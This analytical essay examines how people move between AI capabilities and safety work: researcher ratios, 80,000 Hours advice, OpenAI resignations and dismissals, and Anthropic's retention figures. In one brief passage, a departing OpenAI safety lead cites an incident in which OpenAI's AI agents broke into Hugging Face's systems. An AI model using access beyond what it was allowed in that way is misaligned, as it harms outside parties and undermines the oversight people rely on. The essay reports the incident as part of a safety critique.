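If *x* recruits go into capabilities and *y* into safety, the new ratio is (10,000 + *x*) / (1,000 + *y*). This is below 10 when *x* is less than 10*y*, so the ratio improves if more than one recruit in eleven goes into safety. That threshold equals safety's share of the original workforce, so it rises as the safety field grows. Kidd estimates that the field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. If there were still 10,000 capabilities researchers, the threshold would be one recruit in six at the lower figure and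 two in seven at the higher one.

MATS seems to clear all of these thresholds easily. Someone at MATS, apparently Kidd, replied that the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs is 8 to 1. That is lower than the 56 to 1 among respondents to the 2024 alumni survey. If about 80% of alumni do safety work, as MATS has claimed, a ratio of 8 to 1 implies that about 10% do capabilities work.

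Even the 8 to 1 ratio may be too favourable. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and the data behind the ratio may have the same bias. But only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if everyone who didn't answer the 2024 survey had gone into capabilities, about two in five of the alumni in the two fields would still be working on safety.

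In the same reply, the writer guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, but did not think ten, the figure implied by the 10:1 ratio, was crazy. The writer did not say where 100 came from. The figure matters because it would justify a fellowship that sent 98 of every 100 graduates into capabilities.

### How a better ratio can mean a worse outcome

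The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers matters because safety researchers are trying to finish their work before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose that building such AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, that takes ten years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. In general, the amount of safety research done in time is 100,000 × safety researchers ÷ capabilities researchers. So in this simple model, the ratio determines how much safety research gets done, but not how long the world has to prepare.

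| Recruits into capabilities | Recruits into safety | Capabilities to safety | Years until dangerous AI | Safety researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10:1 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 800 | 5.6:1 | 9.9 | 17,800 |
| 500 | 500 | 7:1 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 9.3:1 | 7.1 | 10,700 |

The second row uses the 8 to 1 ratio from MATS. The last row shows what might happen if one recruit started a company that drew thousands of outsiders into capabilities work. The ratio would still be slightly better than 10:1, and safety researchers would get 7% more done, but the world would have almost three years less to prepare. Governments cannot negotiate a treaty or set up a regulator faster because more people are studying interpretability. If such preparations matter more than technical research, the last row is a loss.

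This is why the career records of ordinary fellows cannot refute the complaint about the companies' founders. MATS could have an excellent placement record and still do harm if one alumnus in a thousand started the next frontier company.

Counting researchers by label can also mislead, because work labelled as safety can improve products. Training on human feedback, for example, came from safety researchers and helped make chatbots profitable. Suppose that in the third row only 50 of the 500 safety recruits do research that would help people control much more capable systems, while the other 450 mainly improve current products. Counting those 450 as capabilities researchers makes the ratio 10,950 to 1,050, or 10.4:1, which is worse than before any recruits arrived.

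One commenter under Bergal's post made a related argument about methods that control today's models but might fail on much more capable ones. The commenter argued that companies will use better versions of these methods to justify releasing more powerful systems. If companies always release systems slightly more powerful than the methods can handle, better methods lead to more dangerous releases. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument, but thought the effect could turn some apparent safety gains into losses.

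The model probably overstates the harm from an ordinary capabilities recruit. If a company would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the recruit does not speed it up. Progress also depends on computing power. Some people in the movement argue that if companies had started building large language models later, they would have had better chips and progressed faster once they began. Others reply that the race after ChatGPT drew investment into chips. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether founding OpenAI sped up AI progress, or by how much.

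### 80,000 Hours and its job board

Many people deciding whether to take particular jobs at AI companies consult 80,000 Hours. For some years its job board described Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI as a company with roles in alignment and safety. Critics thought this made both sound more careful than they were. The board also listed OpenAI jobs that were only loosely connected to safety. In 2023 the organisation published a longer guide to working at leading AI companies, warning that some roles could do great good and others substantial harm.

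In 2024 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. The writer accused OpenAI of failing to give its alignment researchers the computing power it had promised them and of using agreements that kept former employees from criticising it. The writer accepted that some people might do useful work there if they could keep their own judgement among colleagues who disagreed and recognise when supposed safety research was mostly improving the next product. But a job board also reaches many people who cannot do this. The writer did not object to a guide to help people think through the decision, but thought the existing one was out of date. They found the case for removing Anthropic less clear.

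The person who runs the job board replied that they, too, had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, but said that a listing was not an endorsement. The board aimed to help people find work on important problems or gain useful experience, sometimes at organisations whose missions the board's staff disagreed with. After the recent news about OpenAI, the board had limited its listings there to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the company's vacancies. Its entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also linked to the guide.

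The critic then asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI labeled a job "alignment" when it had little to do with alignment. The critic thought there was a 60% chance that this was true of one job then on the board. The manager relied mainly on OpenAI's description of each team, and did not expect those descriptions to be outright lies. The manager said they would change their mind if a team's published research did not match its description. This test is fair but slow, because the research appears only after people have taken the jobs.

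Another critic argued that listing OpenAI's jobs would mostly affect people who knew about the company and were hesitating, by lending it the good name of 80,000 Hours. OpenAI was already the most famous AI company in the world, so the critic thought that anyone who learned of its jobs only through 80,000 Hours was unlikely to do important work there. The argument overlooks people who know the company but not the particular team. It is persuasive about people who were hesitating, however, and 80,000 Hours did later reword its disclaimers to make a listing look less like an endorsement.

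### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, gave much blunter advice in an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He described his own career as a warning. For years he had played down colleagues' fears because he loved his work and could not face the idea that it might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution first. He changed course only after ChatGPT came out. His account clearly shows a job affecting a belief, an effect that the surveys of AI researchers could not detect.

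The letter does not condemn people who stay, and it acknowledges that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But Bengio argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's wish to release its next model. He rejects the argument that the United States must automate AI research before China does, and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He also does not expect enough regulation in time.

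Bengio also offers an alternative in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. According to the letter, the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and it now lacked time and people. Bengio was therefore recruiting for his own organisation. He may still be right, but his case for leaving depends partly on whether LawZero can succeed.

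Robert Wiblin had asked Bengio that question on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April. Bengio hopes to build an AI that makes honest predictions, then turn it into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to Wiblin's summary, critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice and fear that matching frontier companies would cost so much that a safe design would arrive too late. If the critics are right, the existing companies will build the first extremely capable systems, and the safety of those systems will depend on whoever still works there. In the same summary, Wiblin refers listeners to the 80,000 Hours job board for vacancies at LawZero, so the board now advertises jobs both at AI companies and at an alternative to them.

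### The case for staying

People who think safety-minded researchers should stay at AI companies point out, and Bengio concedes, that insiders can study the strongest models and see what a company is planning. Insiders may also notice a danger early enough to report it. Some in the movement even want worried people on capabilities teams, where they can influence colleagues and gain experience that a government would value.

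They also fear what would happen to a company after its worried employees left. Suppose 30 of the 100 people on a capabilities team are worried about extinction. Twenty of them resign, and the company replaces them with equally skilled people who are not worried. The team works as fast as before, but the worried share has fallen from 30% to 10%. Under the job-choice rule, a letter such as Bengio's should most affect people who already value safety most, so they would leave first.

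Staff who stay can also act together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments are likely to take such a request more seriously from employees than from outside campaigners. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from within.

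It is harder to show that this has slowed anything down. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The signatories had not asked any company to stop on its own, so the new training run does not prove that they failed. But it fits Bengio's complaint that company leaders warn about the race while continuing to take part in it.

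In an older forum thread started by a user called Agrippa, one participant was very glad that DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety-conscious researchers, and thought that ostracising them would be a huge mistake. Another agreed that insiders seemed useful but made a harsher comparison, finding it hard to imagine what a well-meaning physicist on the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, since AI companies publish some of their safety research and their staff can change employers, but it does show why a well-meaning insider also needs some way of changing what the organisation does.

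Junior staff probably have the least power to do this. One critic of OpenAI asked how often a new engineer could refuse a task before losing the job. The critic also described a friend who had thought carefully about joining and was sure their work there was good for alignment. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. This is one second-hand story, but Bengio says much the same about himself.

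The case for joining is therefore strongest for someone who has a specific safety job and enough standing to refuse other work, and the case for leaving is strongest for someone whose research mostly helps sell the next model and who could do similar research elsewhere. A third option is to check the companies' work from outside. Joe Benton chose this when he left Anthropic's safety team for the independent evaluator METR. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

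Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, had joined Anthropic. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character. Both men knew the arguments about AI risk thoroughly, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain why one joined Anthropic and the other left.

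### Whether advice changes anyone's career

The best evidence that advice affects careers comes from a survey that Bergal's team ran in 2023. The team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents wrote their own answers, which could include a partner or natural curiosity. The most common answer was university groups, named by 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours, named by 66 (20%). Effective altruism conferences were named by 38 people and Yudkowsky's writing by 37. Only six people named MATS, which was then new.

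60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. Bergal warns that this figure may be too high. The team found some respondents through field-building organisations, and those who knew the team was asking may have had its grants in mind. The answers also mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

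A bigger limitation is that the survey covered only people who had entered the field or were likely to. Suppose 80,000 Hours advised 1,000 people, and 66 of them later worked on catastrophic risks and said its advice had mattered. The survey results would be the same whether the other 934 ignored the advice or 100 of them joined capabilities teams. The survey also does not show whether advice led people to choose a frontier company over a non-profit, which was the issue in the job board dispute.

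Individual accounts give a better idea of how advice works. Bergal collected nine, choosing people whose work seemed valuable, and two of them now work at frontier companies. One is Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who had come across AI safety through online writing at 14 but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge persuaded him that he could explore AI safety without committing his life to it. The call also put him in touch with people in the field, including some at AI companies. He already knew a few of them but had not felt able to contact them.

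After graduating, Nanda nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He chose a year of safety internships instead, one of them at DeepMind, and then joined Anthropic. If his memory is accurate, a single call helped to steer him away from finance and towards two frontier AI companies. The call seems to have changed what he did more than what he believed, since he had known the arguments for years. His account also supports the critic who said that a job listing mainly affects people who are hesitating.

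The other is Gabriel Wu, who received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined a weekly dining-hall discussion of the subject and later ran the university's AI safety group. Its older members pressed him to apply for programmes, and Wu thinks he would have been much less likely to join one without their encouragement. Several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment.

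Some of the others thought advice had mostly saved them time. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends at Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Advice can also pressure people it does not suit. One commenter had met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pushed towards AI regardless of their skills or interests.

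None of these accounts shows how people respond to advice to leave a company, which would mean giving up pay and colleagues they already have. 80,000 Hours could learn more by recording people's plans before an advice call and checking their jobs two years later. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could also compare the people it advised with similar applicants it turned away.

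## OpenAI: who joined, who stayed and who left

OpenAI's founders started it partly because they were worried about AI, but by 2022 most of its staff had joined for other reasons. Many of its safety researchers have since left. Most of them resigned, often because they thought the company gave safety too little priority. OpenAI dismissed others over their handling of confidential information, and it is much harder to tell whether their beliefs contributed to their dismissal.

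### The staff in 2022

In a 2022 forum post, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, counted roughly 100 people there in capabilities research, 30 in alignment research and 15 in policy research. Together they made up about half the organisation, so alignment researchers were about a tenth of all staff. That is about three times the 3.4% in Bloomberg's 2026 tally of safety staff at four companies, though the two counts may define safety work differently.

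Hilton's impression, not based on a survey, was that only a minority of employees would name reducing existential risk as their main reason for joining. He thought considerably more would name reducing risk of some kind, or another principle in OpenAI's charter. Existential risk mattered more to people in safety roles, and some employees had come to care about it after they joined. These observations suggest both self-selection and changes of belief on the job, but one insider's impressions are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

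A group of OpenAI staff had already left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Hilton thought people misunderstood how this had affected safety research. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four still worked at OpenAI in 2022 and none worked at Anthropic. Interpretability research suffered much more, because Chris Olah, who had led it, left to co-found Anthropic. Several of his former team stayed at OpenAI, but most of them moved to other topics.

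### The letter backing Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, about 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter in which they called on the board to resign and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. He soon returned as chief executive.

OpenAI had returned to interpretability by then, and one of its papers used a language model to explain what individual neurons in another model do. One of the paper's ten authors had left the company, and readers of an online forum found it odd that only five of the other nine had signed.

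Suppose each of the nine had a 90% chance of signing, independently of the others. There are 126 ways to choose four people from nine, so the chance of exactly four refusals is 126 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.74%. The chance of four or more refusals is about 0.8%. On its face, this suggests that safety researchers were less loyal to Altman than their colleagues were.

But the comparison is weak because people picked this group after noticing it looked unusual. If they had looked at 50 separate groups of nine, the chance of at least one having so few signatures would have been about 34%. Signatures were also still arriving, and if two more authors had signed a day later, the chance of a result at least that low would have risen from 0.8% to 23%. Team members also talk to each other, so their decisions were probably not independent.

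It is also unclear what signing the letter showed about an employee's views on safety, because employees who wanted to protect the value of their shares had a reason to sign regardless. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-author of the paper, voted to remove Altman, then signed the letter, and left OpenAI six months later.

By the end of August 2024, at least five of the nine authors had left OpenAI: Sutskever, Jan Leike, William Saunders, Steven Bills and Jeffrey Wu. Leaving is better evidence of discontent than withholding a signature, although people also leave for many reasons unrelated to safety.

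### The departures of 2024

Lists of people who left OpenAI often combine resignations with dismissals. A resignation shows what the employee chose, whereas a dismissal shows what the employer chose, so a combined count cannot distinguish self-selection from screening. The best-known departures of 2024 include both:

| Person | Month | How they left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February | Resigned | None |
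| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged a leak |
| Pavel Izmailov | April | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged a leak |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Resigned | A personal project |
| Jan Leike | May | Resigned | Disagreement over the company's priorities |
| John Schulman | August | Resigned | A wish to concentrate on alignment |
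| Miles Brundage | October | Resigned | More independence and freedom to publish |

Sutskever and Leike jointly led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. They left in the same week. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely, while Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023.

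The reasons people gave for leaving in this period are unreliable because OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing their shares. When someone asked Saunders why he had left, he answered "no comment". Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up 85% of his family's net worth. In terms of the job-choice rule, he placed a very high value on being free to speak. OpenAI later dropped the threat to people's shares.

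Schulman's departure fits the pattern less well. He moved to Anthropic to work on alignment but said a lack of support at OpenAI was not his reason. A researcher can prefer another company's safety team without thinking their own employer is reckless.

#### Were the losses unusually high?

In May 2024 the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI* listed seven safety researchers who had left the company within six months. They were the first six people in the table and Ryan Lowe. The post compares them with a superalignment team of about 20. Perhaps three of the 20 had resigned, fewer than the third of the team that the comparison suggests, because Lowe and Kokotajlo did not clearly belong to the team and OpenAI had dismissed two of the other five.

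OpenAI has not published a turnover rate that would show whether the team's resignations by May were unusual. If a fifth of the company's employees left every year, a team of 20 would lose two people in a typical six months, and three or more about a third of the time. On that assumption, the number of resignations was unremarkable, but they included both of the team's leaders.

By August the losses were harder to dismiss as ordinary turnover. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had reduced the staff working on AGI safety from about 30 people to about 16. At a turnover of a fifth a year, a group of 30 would lose about six. The count is one former employee's estimate and depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety, but it would have to be badly wrong for the losses to be normal.

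Many of those who left OpenAI stayed in safety or policy. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic. Brundage had led a team that worked on policies for the company and society, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). He went to do policy research in the non-profit sector, and OpenAI offered to support that work. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She cited changes in the company's culture and in her ability to do safety work, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work, joined a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and Schulman later moved there too.

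Reorganisations make it even harder to count who stayed. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024. In August 2026 it also broke up its Preparedness team, which had tried to anticipate catastrophic risks, and gave parts of the work to other groups. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring safety closer to model development, according to CTech. A count of only the people on dedicated safety teams would fall in either case, even if everyone kept doing the same work.

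### Leo Gao's account from inside

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote the interpretability paper, explained the pattern in an online discussion before the dismissals of October 2026. He wrote that "selective hiring is very real", by which he meant applicants' choices more than recruiters'. He said that many people who worry about existential risk refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a great deal often become very stressed and leave largely for that reason.

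In most of the cases Gao knew, people worried about existential risk had left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Aschenbrenner was the only person he knew of whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and the circumstances were complicated. Gao did not think the lack of other firings was because everyone else had kept quiet.

Gao's account relies on what he heard from colleagues and acquaintances, and he still worked for the company. He could more easily see who left than who never applied. But his explanation fits Leike's complaint about computing power and Campbell's about safety work, and he had little reason to invent an account that makes his employer look unattractive to worried researchers.

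Another participant asked how people who work together every day could disagree so deeply about whether their work might cause human extinction, and whether the subject was taboo. Gao thought the disagreement could be explained without a taboo. He argued that most people treat their work as just a job and care more about their pay, colleagues and families than about where their industry is going. He doubted that a typical Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones.

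He also blamed growth. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and a company that hires only people who share its views cannot grow that fast. New groups from Google or Amazon bring their old employer's culture with them. Hiring can change a workforce even if nobody leaves. Suppose a company starts with 100 employees, half of them worried about extinction, and doubles every year for three years. If one recruit in ten is worried, the company ends up with 120 worried people out of 800. Their share falls from 50% to 15%, even though their number more than doubles.

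One critic thought Gao was too generous. The critic wrote that a company has filtered out worried people if its conduct discourages them from applying and makes those already inside feel sidelined. Gao's distinction still matters, because changing recruiters would do little to bring back people who object to the company's priorities. But the critic is right that employers can influence self-selection. When leaders decide how much computing power a safety team gets, they also affect who will want to join it.

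### Responsible staff, irresponsible company

Gao was contributing to a discussion of an argument by Vojta Kovarik, an AI researcher, that a company can act recklessly even if every employee is a decent person. Kovarik starts from the point that, in purely financial terms, bankruptcy is as bad for shareholders as the end of the world, because the company is worth nothing to them either way.

For example, suppose racing ahead has a 10% chance of destroying the world, while going slowly has an 11% chance of bankrupting the company. If racing has no other advantage, almost anyone would go slowly. But a company that followed only its financial interests would race, because it would have a slightly better chance of surviving.

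The employees might be expected to stop it. Kovarik suggests several ways in which they could fail to do so:

- The company pays people enough to overcome their reluctance, or offers them a chance to shape the future.
- It hires people who do not believe in the danger, or who are unlikely to object.
- Each dissenter expects the company to replace them if they refuse a task, so refusing alone seems pointless.
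- Only a few employees know about the danger, and they have little contact with the rest.

The third mechanism is a coordination problem. If all the engineers on a project refused, the company would have to stop, but each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Kovarik notes that replacing people also hurts the company, since it causes delays and the replacements are usually less skilled. One engineer's refusal therefore achieves something, though perhaps too little to make up for a lost salary.

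A company can lose its worried employees without planning to or dismissing them, if their projects are short of money or they dislike the culture enough to leave. Leike's account of struggling for computing power fits this, although it would also fit an ordinary dispute over a scarce resource. Kovarik offers the mechanisms as possibilities and does not claim that they are the main influences on any real company.

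Several replies questioned how much conflict there is between companies and their staff. One commenter said that employees often think their company's survival makes the world safer, because a careful company can lobby for good policies and take cheap precautions that a rival might skip. The company would not need to silence or buy off such employees, because they would agree with its decision to take a risk. This explanation seems at least as plausible as Kovarik's, and it matches what company researchers told Jasmine Sun about the race. The commenter still found it worrying that people at so many companies think their own employer is the responsible one.

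Kovarik and another participant also discussed how to test for selective hiring. A company might never ask about existential risk but still reject applicants who worry about it for poor "culture fit". Kovarik compared this with research on discrimination, where an employer can treat women unfairly without any written policy. But a critic who finds no evidence can always suggest a more indirect mechanism, and could end up accusing a company that has done nothing wrong. Admissions data like that held by MATS would help settle the question.

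### Resignation over advertising in February 2026

People also leave OpenAI on principle for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 because the company had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and she announced her decision in a New York Times essay. Users had told the chatbot private things, and Hitzig feared that OpenAI would eventually use this information to manipulate them. According to Tech Brew (2026), OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected advertising income to give the company a strong incentive to break its own rules.

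Leike and Hitzig both thought commercial pressure was overriding caution, a shared view that a survey about existential risk would probably have missed. Views about an employer's honesty may predict departures better than views about AI do. Sources described much the same thing to Vox in 2024, when they said safety-minded staff had lost faith in Altman.

### Dismissals in April 2024 and October 2026

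OpenAI has twice dismissed researchers who worked on safety, each time over confidential information. In 2024 it accused Aschenbrenner and Izmailov of leaking. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, and says Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and spent only part of his time at the company on safety.

Aschenbrenner gives a different account, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had refused to sign the letter backing Altman. He had also written a memo about weak security at OpenAI, which he shared with the board after a serious security incident. The company reprimanded him for sharing it. He says it then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a document that contained nothing confidential. OpenAI had not responded more than a week after he gave this account, so this is only his side. His account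 concerns security and loyalty as much as existential risk.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three more researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and said all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they were accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they broke its rules (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

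The three denied this in an open letter on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. The next day OpenAI accused them of "a significant breach of trust" and denied firing them over their safety warnings, CNA reported in *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026).

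Outsiders cannot judge this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said at the time that the kind of information involved was crucial to whether such a drastic step was justified. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret.

The dismissals could affect safety staff more than others even if OpenAI did not care what anyone believed. Safety researchers often work with outside evaluators, so they have more opportunities to break a confidentiality rule than someone who trains models in a closed team. OpenAI has not published a comparison with how it treats capabilities researchers who share similar information, which would be needed to tell whether it applies its rules evenly.

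The dispute may affect other staff even after it ends. If safety researchers now avoid outside evaluators for fear of losing their jobs, this will give those who value openness most a new reason to leave and discourage applicants who share their views from joining.

### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned. Reports of his essay did not connect the two events. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned in September.

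Robinson described himself as one of the longest-serving people at OpenAI. The company's growth explains much of this, so it is weak evidence of a mass departure. If the company doubled every year, as Gao said, fewer than one employee in ten could have been there for three and a half years even if nobody had ever left.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the dismissed researchers had helped investigate that incident.

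Robinson did not blame his colleagues. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that they are "smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". This is close to Kovarik's view that good people can work for a dangerous company. If Robinson is right, hiring more people who worry about AI would not be enough, because they would face the same deadlines. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

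Some readers were cynical about his timing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. Shareholdings matter to anyone who studies departures, though they have no bearing on whether Robinson's criticisms are correct. Another year's pay means less to someone who is already rich, so long-serving staff can afford to act on a smaller mission premium. Newer employees with the same worries may stay because they can't afford to leave.

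OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Robinson had objected that the company usually makes such improvements after something has gone wrong.

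## Anthropic: hiring people who worry about AI

At Anthropic, people who build the models are often as afraid of AI as people who study its safety. The company attracts many researchers from its rivals and loses few, even though some of its senior staff say openly that AI could kill everyone. Those who stay often argue that a less careful company would otherwise build powerful AI first. Fast hiring and a fast-rising share price also help explain why few leave.

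### The mission and the people it attracts

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone optimistic about AI could join on those terms as easily as someone who fears human extinction. The Anthropic Fellows programme is a little more demanding, since it has asked for people committed to, or at least interested in, safe AI.

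Employees describe a stronger culture than the official wording suggests. Jacob Coxon, who left in September 2026, told New York Magazine that staff write essays to argue with one another, call themselves ants, and will move to dull or less prestigious jobs if the mission requires it. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) recounts the interview for Chinese readers.

According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers voice their fears in private but tone them down for the press. The prospectus fits that description. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds only brief mentions of existential risk in it and thinks the company plays down the danger. Recruits may therefore not learn how worried Anthropic's leaders are until they join.

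It is harder to tell whether interviewers select for worry about AI. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimates that candidates accept 95% of Anthropic's job offers. If that is right, nearly all the sorting happens before people get an offer, when they decide whether to apply and when Anthropic chooses among applicants. Anthropic has not published how often it makes offers to applicants with different views, so outsiders cannot tell how much each stage contributes.

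### Who stays and who moves

SignalFire also produced the best-known figures on retention. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always update.

The Anthropic figure also describes very few people. The recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023 (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*), and the company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023 (Pasricha, *Pro Weekly*). With a group of about 100, chance could move the result by eight percentage points either way. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind could therefore be due to chance, though its lead over OpenAI is probably real. People who joined a small start-up before the boom may also have little in common with recent recruits. SignalFire's next report (2026)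 did not repeat the comparison, and described frontier companies as increasingly similar to other large technology firms.

Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published them in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
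|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | – |

The ratios of hires to departures are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. Faster hiring raises a company's ratio even if people leave at the same rate, so the ratios make fast-growing companies look better. The growth figures allow a rough correction. If Anthropic starts a year with 100 researchers and engineers and ends it with 252, it has gained 152. At 22 hires per departure, it gains a net 21 people for each one who leaves, which implies about seven departures. If OpenAI also starts with 100, a gain of 97 at 5.7 hires per departure implies about 21 departures.

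As a share of average headcount during the year, departures were about 4% at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI. SignalFire puts attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are crude estimates, because they combine departures from 2025 with growth rates that cover several years. But the difference between the two companies is large, and growth alone does not explain it.

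At a growth rate of 152% a year, about three in five of Anthropic's researchers and engineers have been there for less than a year, and more than a third for less than six months. Coxon told Axios that employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, so the newest employees have a financial reason not to leave yet.

People who change companies tend to move to Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to go from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. It is unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for company size. If it didn't, size would explain part of the gap. At the end of 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, so if people at each company had been equally likely to switch, about 2.6 would have gone to Anthropic for every one who went to OpenAI. That would leave about a threefold difference. SignalFire's ratio for DeepMind was nearly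 11 to 1, and DeepMind is also older and larger than Anthropic.

### Mission, pay and shares

In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally offered enormous pay to leading researchers at other companies to bring them to Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the offers because he thought this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said that employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. Under the job-choice rule, an employee who turns down higher pay must value something else about the current job, plausibly the mission.

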